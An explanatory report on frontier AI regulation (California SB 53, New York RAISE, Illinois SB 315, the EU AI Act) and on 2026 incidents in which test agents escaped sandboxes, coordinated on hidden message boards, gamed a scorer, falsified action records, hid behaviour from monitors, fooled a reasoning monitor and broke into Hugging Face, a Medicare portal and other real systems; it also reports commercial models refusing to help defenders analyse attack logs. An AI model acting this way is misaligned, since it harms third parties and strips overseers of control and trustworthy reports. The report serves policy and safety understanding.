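# Governing frontier AI after the 2026 laboratory incidents: international coordination, US oversight bills and control of access

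## What is a frontier AI model, and what rules covered it before summer 2026?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The best-known families are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. These models can write software, translate a contract or explain a medical paper. When a developer connects them to tools such as a browser or a command line, they can also work through long tasks by themselves, as "agents". Only a handful of companies, called frontier developers, train these models. Governments began writing rules aimed at these developers in 2023. Those rules became the starting point for new proposals in the summer of 2026, after AI agents being tested at leading developers attacked outside computer systems.

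Training a model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Lawmakers use the total amount of arithmetic this takes as a rough measure of capability, because a company can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. The usual legal threshold is 10^26 operations in total, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second without pause, would reach that total in about 116 days. The threshold comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023. It remains the reference point for most state bills, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS.

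It is hard to tell from outside which models exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations. CSIS, relying on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, counted three as of May 2026 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. That list is a poor guide to which developers are covered. It includes no model from Anthropic, whose Mythos alarmed the White House in April with its reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities. Coverage under the state laws depends on the operations a developer actually used, including those for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, whether or not an outsider has estimated them.

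The deeper objection is that the amount of computation used to train a model may stop being a good guide to how dangerous it is, because better methods could put the same abilities into a smaller model. New York's legislators tried to address this by also covering "distilled" models, which learn from the outputs of larger ones, but later dropped the idea. The provision would still have missed small, dangerous models made in other ways.

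### Hosted models, open weights and safeguards

A developer's control over a model after release depends on where the weights are. A hosted model stays on computers run by the developer or a cloud company, and users send requests and receive answers over the internet without getting the weights. The developer can therefore record requests, block some of them, suspend accounts, limit the service to certain customers, replace the model with a corrected version or shut it down. A government can also order the developer to restrict access, but such an order can work only while the developer still controls access. On June 12, 2026, the US government issued an export control directive that, according to CSIS, blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and its sibling model Fable.

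An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, such as DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Openness lets people study the model, adapt it and keep their data on their own machines. The developer can attach licence terms and take down its own download page, but it cannot see what people do with copies already made, or restrict or recall them.

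The same difference affects safeguards, the measures meant to stop a released model from helping with dangerous requests. Some safeguards are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse. Developers can also add filters that screen requests and answers, and monitoring that looks for patterns of misuse across an account. Someone who downloads the weights gets the trained refusals without the filters or the monitoring, and can weaken the refusals with further training. When a developer hosts the model, it can repair safeguards that fail.

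Developers use some models in-house to write code and run experiments for months before releasing them, and never release others. This practice raises the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better AI systems. The main concern is that if each model shortens the work on the next, outside testers, legislators and the developer's own safety staff will have less time to learn what a model can do before its successor arrives. One suggested response is pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the capabilities of frontier models grow without halting development. In September 2026, Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws, called on the companies to agree on pacing, with independent verification, until safety research catches up (Capitol Releases, *Lawmakers Behind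 State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, 2026). Their own laws mainly require disclosure and don't limit how fast capabilities can grow.

### California's SB 53

California's legislature first passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and imposed duties on auditors and operators of computing clusters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, warning that a law about only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". On September 29, 2025, he signed its lighter successor, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). It was the only one of the three state laws in force in June 2026.

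Under SB 53, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they manage catastrophic risk. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten topics for the framework, including the thresholds at which the company treats a capability as dangerous, the precautions it then takes, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using a model internally, such as the model evading human oversight. It defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a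 model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

By the time it releases a new model, every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details if they explain why. The requirement applies only on release, so a model that only employees and outside testers use needs no such report. Every three months, or on another reasonable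 schedule of its choosing, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. The office accepts these summaries confidentially through a portal. Members of the public can also use the portal to report an incident, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

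The company largely decides what its framework contains. A California State Assembly analysis noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, says by contrast that the law sets a low minimum, since a company need only adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it. In February 2026 the group accused OpenAI of failing to meet even that minimum when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. California's attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing state law, but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

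All frontier developers, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident". The statute recognizes four kinds:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to draw out that behavior, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

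The developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer faces no fine under it for failing to report an incident. SB 53 also bars retaliation against employees who work on these risks and alert the authorities.

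These definitions leave a wide gap. A developer whose agent breaks into another company's computers, injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage must report it only if the agent also deceived the developer in the way just described. The local news article *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's July 2026 incident. In August OpenAI asked the state to extend the law, which it had once opposed, to models still in training or evaluation (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

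### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul thought the draft of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was too broad and too vague, and she signed it in December 2025 only after the legislature agreed to change it. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. They aligned the act with California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it did not yet bind anyone in June 2026.

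The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same 10^26 and $500 million thresholds as SB 53 and covers the same four kinds of incident. Its requirements for the framework and transparency reports are also nearly identical. The deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter, at 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. Large developers must also file a statement of their ownership and contact details before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, renew it every two years and pay a share of the cost of supervision. A new office in the Department of Financial Services administers the act and can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature.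 The New York office's powers may matter more than the act's larger fines. RAISE has no whistleblower protections of its own because legislators removed them from an earlier version, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity.

The Illinois legislature adopted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on May 29, 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), but the bill still awaited the governor's signature on June 9 (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, making Illinois the first state to require yearly outside audits of frontier developers, according to the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and the audits become compulsory only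 on January 1, 2028.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, but the developer can require it to read them on the premises and take no copies. The auditor's report covers whether the company substantially complied, where it departed from the requirements and how well its internal controls work. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The audit tests compliance with the act's framework and disclosure rules, so passing it is weak evidence that the framework itself is good. The requirement still goes further than California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Drafts of both included outside evaluation, and CSIS attributes the fragility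 of that provision to industry opposition.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in June 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Enacted, not yet in force | Passed, awaiting signature |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits in 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
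| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

The three texts are similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats them as one regulatory template. All three let state officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, but in Illinois the federal rule must also require independent audits. Congress had passed no general frontier AI law by June 2026, and the Trump administration wanted any such law to override state frontier AI laws.

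### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which dates from June 2024, covers more models and more kinds of harm than the American rules. According to CSIS, providers of general-purpose models above 10^23 operations must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. At 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, the law treats a model as posing "systemic risk", and its provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The European AI Office can give smaller models the same designation. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that about eighteen models met the EU threshold and three met the American one.

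The act states these duties broadly and leaves the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice. Companies that sign it commit to outside evaluation of their models, unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or the company cannot find qualified experts. Industry objected that this commitment went beyond the act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

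The code sets more deadlines for reporting incidents than any of the American laws. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The code has no minimum of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so a break-in by an AI agent could be reportable in Europe within five days even if the incident fell outside California's definition.

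### CAISI and the AI summits

The US government had a body that tested frontier models, but no law required companies to submit to testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed under President Trump. It examines what models can do and the implications for national security, if possible before public release. By June 2026, CAISI had testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CSIS. These agreements were voluntary, and an executive order that month on early government access to models kept participation voluntary.

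The change of name was part of a wider shift away from safety, which is easiest to see in the international AI summits. Britain hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, where governments committed to risk-based policies in the Bletchley Declaration. At Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies made the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 20 companies have signed by CSIS's count. The third meeting, in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit, and India held the 2026 meeting as the AI Impact Summit. By then, discussion focused more on sovereignty, investment and adoption than on safety, and Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Seoul commitments still stood, but companies kept them unevenly. When the Midas Project graded the signatories, Anthropic received a B–, and the other leading developers got a C or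 worse.

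## What happened in the 2026 laboratory incidents?

The incidents that changed the debate in the summer of 2026 happened while developers were still training and testing models, but California requires transparency reports only when a company releases a model. In the largest incident, in July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude models had also broken into outside systems. OpenAI later disclosed more cases, including one at an Australian government health portal.

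### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, to decide what safeguards they would need. The test, called ExploitGym, asks an agent to exploit a flaw in a program and bring back a secret piece of text, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access, but the agents could fetch software packages from an internal server that was connected to the internet. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that stop customers from using its models for hacking, to find the upper limit of the models' abilities. ExploitGym is very hard, and before the incident OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, according to the company's main public account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

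The trouble began two months earlier, in training, when an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note on the package server on May 12 asking other agents for it. Others found the note and added their own, and the server became a message board for agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. By May 26 agents were also using a flaw in the server to reach the internet, and an internal team saw some of this around then. A month later, agents working on ExploitGym took administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced the activity, including the message board, to the test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4 the server failed under the agents' traffic. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on July 7.

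The agents had a new message board by the next day. The fullest account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two of whom are staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board between July 8 and July 13, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded from it that the automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag.

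Hundreds of agents therefore tried to make the cheating look legitimate. They attempted to substitute easier targets, falsify records of their own actions and learn how the scorer worked. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work because agents suspected the company stored material about ExploitGym. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. By the afternoon of July 11, agents were running their own commands on the company's servers, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. Hugging Face reconstructed some 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, according to Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that most of these actions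 failed, but the agents could try so many paths so quickly that some led further into the company's systems.

Hugging Face and OpenAI at first described the break-in as an attempt to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues found that learning about the scorer was the more important motive, since many agents already had their flags. The agents also guessed wrong about the scorer. The version OpenAI used did not check how an agent had obtained the flag, so the attack did not improve their scores.

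The agents' written reasoning shows that many recognized that the attack was out of bounds. One described itself as "attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope". A second agent hesitated to run unauthorized code, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack accelerated quickly joined in. Some refused on ethical grounds, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

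Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release and had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

### Who noticed, and what was the damage?

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack, through its own AI-assisted monitoring. It shut the attackers out, reported the case to law enforcement and went public on July 16, when it still did not know whose agents they were. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also reports that commercial AI models refused to help analyze the attack logs, because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines.

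OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 an alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's network. The next day OpenAI connected that activity with the attack and told Hugging Face, and on July 21 it told the public. People familiar with the investigation said OpenAI noticed nothing until well after Hugging Face had contained the attack and the FBI had learned of it, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) described its contacts with Hugging Face and the maker of the package server, but did not mention notifying any government.

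The agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems from July 11 to July 13. They kept attacking OpenAI's research network until July 19, when they gained administrator control of a cluster of machines. The same day, agents running on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to get back into the package server. That model belonged to the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was preparing to release.

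At Hugging Face, the agents ran commands on dozens of servers, took credentials for the company's cloud accounts, code and internal messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to the tests. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but it had to rebuild servers and replace credentials. The agents also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

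OpenAI locked away the research model. It also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. The first message board had appeared during this trial-and-error stage of training. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on August 26, when the company published its findings alongside those of METR and Redwood.

The outside investigation provides strong evidence about how the agents behaved during one week, but much weaker evidence about OpenAI's own conduct. The three investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But the agreed scope excluded the events in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own network, and the quality of the company's safeguards and response. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the investigators reported no important redactions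 beyond those they had marked.

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said these terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). David Krueger of the University of Montreal pointed to the more general problem that groups like METR depend on the companies they investigate for future access. Outsiders have little evidence beyond OpenAI's own account of why staff let the tests continue after the June alert.

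### Anthropic's review of its own tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic began the search and halted all such tests on July 23, and by the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, a Claude model had broken into an outside organization's real systems. Anthropic's instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment, built by the outside firm Irregular, open to the internet, so the models did not need to escape it.

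In the exercises, a model was supposed to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a flag. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data, and it continued after identifying the company as real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further in. An internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped after identifying the company as unrelated to the exercise.

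Anthropic notified the organizations on July 27 and published its findings three days later. By then it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, which means making a model act as its developer intends. It later withdrew that judgment. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. In that incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

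After studying the first three incidents more closely, Anthropic changed its view of why they had happened. It concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran parts of its transcript with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more readily but still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's first explanation had relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and the company now says it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. It also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked, which the July report had not mentioned.

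METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents on broader terms than it had at OpenAI. It will have at least eight weeks and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

A government tester had a similar problem. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In that case, the institute had given the model internet access on purpose.

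### What OpenAI disclosed later

After a Reuters report, OpenAI confirmed in early September that its agents had taken over DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki. Nolan reports that independent researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents there. Over about two months, the agents had traded tips on cheating in tests and hiding their behavior from human monitors. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent pointed the others to a backup page.

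Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents. The European Commission confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when it arrived. After the Hugging Face attack, US Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company had refused to answer.

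On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces what followed the breach through documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay in responding, but the government added to it. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, during a review of billions of runs, but the company didn't tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until September 10. It did so by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency first saw the email almost 36 hours later and took until September 15 to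 confirm the vulnerability. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September, saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He also complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). Three other Australian government systems may also have been compromised, according to Hollingworth (*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026). The government has since set up a taskforce and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

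By then OpenAI had begun to disclose incidents under a new framework. It released the first six on September 17 (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By October 16 it had published 19 cases, most from May or June. The latest four involved financial, medical and government data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI classed two of the four as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

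| Date in 2026 | Developer | System affected | Harm | Delay before disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Anthropic | Outside organizations' systems | Unauthorized access | At least seven months |
| From April | Anthropic | Three organizations, and 15 systems that ran a malicious package | Stolen credentials, access to production data, deleted records | Up to four months |
| Around June | OpenAI | DseWiki, a German wiki | More than 15,000 unwanted edits by AI agents | Until September, after a press report |
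| June 19 | OpenAI | Australian Medicare statistics portal | Access to non-public data and program files | 83 days to the agency, about 14 weeks to the public |
| July 11–13 | OpenAI | Hugging Face | Stolen credentials, private code and limited internal data | Nine days to Hugging Face, ten to the public |

The shortest delay in the table was before OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face attack, the only case in which the victim had already announced a break-in and begun to investigate. The other delays ran to months, partly because the developers did not know what their agents had done. The last 29 days of the Medicare delay were different because OpenAI had a written record of the breach and had not told the agency.

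### How serious were the incidents?

The incidents can be read as contained engineering failures that did little damage, and much of the evidence supports that reading. Nobody was hurt, and the data that agents took from Hugging Face's customers concerned the tests. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It sent destructive commands to the company's cloud service only as simulations.

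The remedies also look fairly ordinary. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, and found that attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. It also calculated that its monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. But this calculation is for the system OpenAI was using in August, so it may partly reflect hindsight.

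The word "contained" is the weak point in this reading. Hugging Face itself stopped the attack on its servers, while the agents carried on inside OpenAI's network for another six days. OpenAI had also repaired the package server once before, but the agents were back on the internet within two days of the tests resuming.

Better isolation also does not determine how a model will behave when isolation fails. Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic cautions that the models may behave differently in a real setting. It also found that one type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed what Mythos 5 did in the original incident because the model had written that it was in a simulation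 and the monitor accepted this.

People don't usually judge a break-in by how little damage it did. The security expert Bruce Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He thought the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. A commenter on Schneier's post replied that intent would be hard to prove because OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness.

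In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), uses the Hugging Face incident to argue for pacing frontier AI. He accepts that the economic damage was minimal but thinks it is the wrong thing to look at. He argues that a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could have caused catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

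The investigation supports the first half of this argument. Working together, the agents reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long run. Some stopped working on their own tasks and collected credentials and access because these might be useful to the group. At Hugging Face, they had administrator-level access to parts of the company's systems and could have done far more harm than they did. The damage stayed small largely because they were pursuing a test score. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and expects other models, including open-weight ones, to have comparable abilities soon.

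The forecast of catastrophe also assumes that misalignment will stay as bad while capabilities grow. Anthropic's drop from 80% to 30% is some evidence against that, though it comes from a simulation. The forecast further assumes that the agents could sustain an attack. In July they often got in each other's way, and activity at Hugging Face fell sharply on July 12 as many runs ended and the search turned up little about the scorer. They also ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could stop them by ending the test, whereas agents running a lasting botnet would have to keep going without their developer's machines. The agents tampered with records to fool an automated scorer, but Greenblatt reported that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

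Nobody knows how often such incidents happen. Developers found almost all of the known cases by searching their own records, and the number found depends on how thoroughly they looked. Anthropic's first search missed the January break-in, and OpenAI took almost two months to find the Medicare breach. Comparing OpenAI's 19 cases with Anthropic's four is therefore not a reliable way to judge whose models are safer. The two companies searched different sets of runs and used different criteria for what to publish, and a developer that has published no cases may not have searched at all.

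## How does vetted access to the most cyber-capable models work?

OpenAI was running ExploitGym in July to decide what safeguards its models would need. That decision is hard because attackers and defenders want much the same help. A company that wants to repair a flaw in its software has to find it first, and often has to show that an outsider could exploit it. An attacker goes through the same steps. Security specialists call such abilities "dual use". In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both responded by giving the general public a model that refuses most hacking work, and giving users whose identity and purpose the company has checked a model that refuses less.

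### Why developers split access by user

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone make it do things its owner didn't allow. An exploit is the code or series of steps that takes advantage of it. Until recently, few people had the skill to find serious vulnerabilities in well-tested software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown ones within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had reached five million times without catching the problem. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several vulnerabilities so that an attacker could go from an ordinary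 account to complete control of the machine. It found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

A developer can block this kind of work for everyone, and Anthropic's general models block most of it. But a filter can use only the text of the conversation. A request to test a login page for a certain flaw can read the same whether it comes from the site's owner or a thief, so a filter strict enough to stop the thief also stops the owner. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that by August many defenders were getting high refusal rates from all the leading models. The argument for vetting is that information about the user can distinguish requests that look identical.

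In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. On that reasoning, restricted access gives defenders a temporary head start, though how much this protects them depends on what attackers can get elsewhere.

### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to its model Mythos Preview. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The launch partners were the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, Cisco, Apple and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical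 software also received access. They could use the model to scan their own code and open-source software, and to stage attacks on their own systems. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organizations.

By June 2, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic then added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Techzine, citing the Financial Times, reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also had access. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining.

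Anthropic selected organizations by how much damage an attack on their code could do. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to distribute a scarce tool, but it favors large organizations almost by definition. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced cyber capabilities, far more than it could choose individually. It also reported that the slow part of the work was now checking flaws, reporting them and getting them patched, rather than finding them.

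### One model with two sets of safeguards

To expand access, Anthropic needed a version of the model that it could release to people it had not vetted. On June 2 it said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for that. By June 9 it had judged its new safeguards ready and released the same model under two names.

Claude Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for signs of misuse. When a classifier flagged a request as related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user was notified. The same happened when someone seemed to be extracting the model's abilities to train a competitor. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious and expected them to catch some harmless requests, but said that more than 95% of sessions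 involved no switch. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model without the cyber safeguards, and at first Anthropic offered it only to members of Glasswing.

Vetted access covers one field at a time. Anthropic planned to give selected biology researchers a model version with the biology and chemistry filters turned off but the cyber filters left on. Similarly, a security tester approved for Mythos gets no extra freedom in virology.

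The US government's export control directive of June 12 interrupted access to both models. Later that month Anthropic began restoring Mythos to selected organizations with the government's permission (Moon 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). In August the company built Mythos 5 into Claude Security, its code-scanning product, and announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

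The current pair, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, came out on November 9 and follows the same plan. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as one underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while Mythos requires approval. Vetted users pay the same price as everyone else, $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $40 per million of output. That is about a third of what Mythos Preview cost once a partner's credits ran out. But the arrangement depends on Fable's filters, because anyone who got around them would have much of what Mythos offers without applying for it.

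### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

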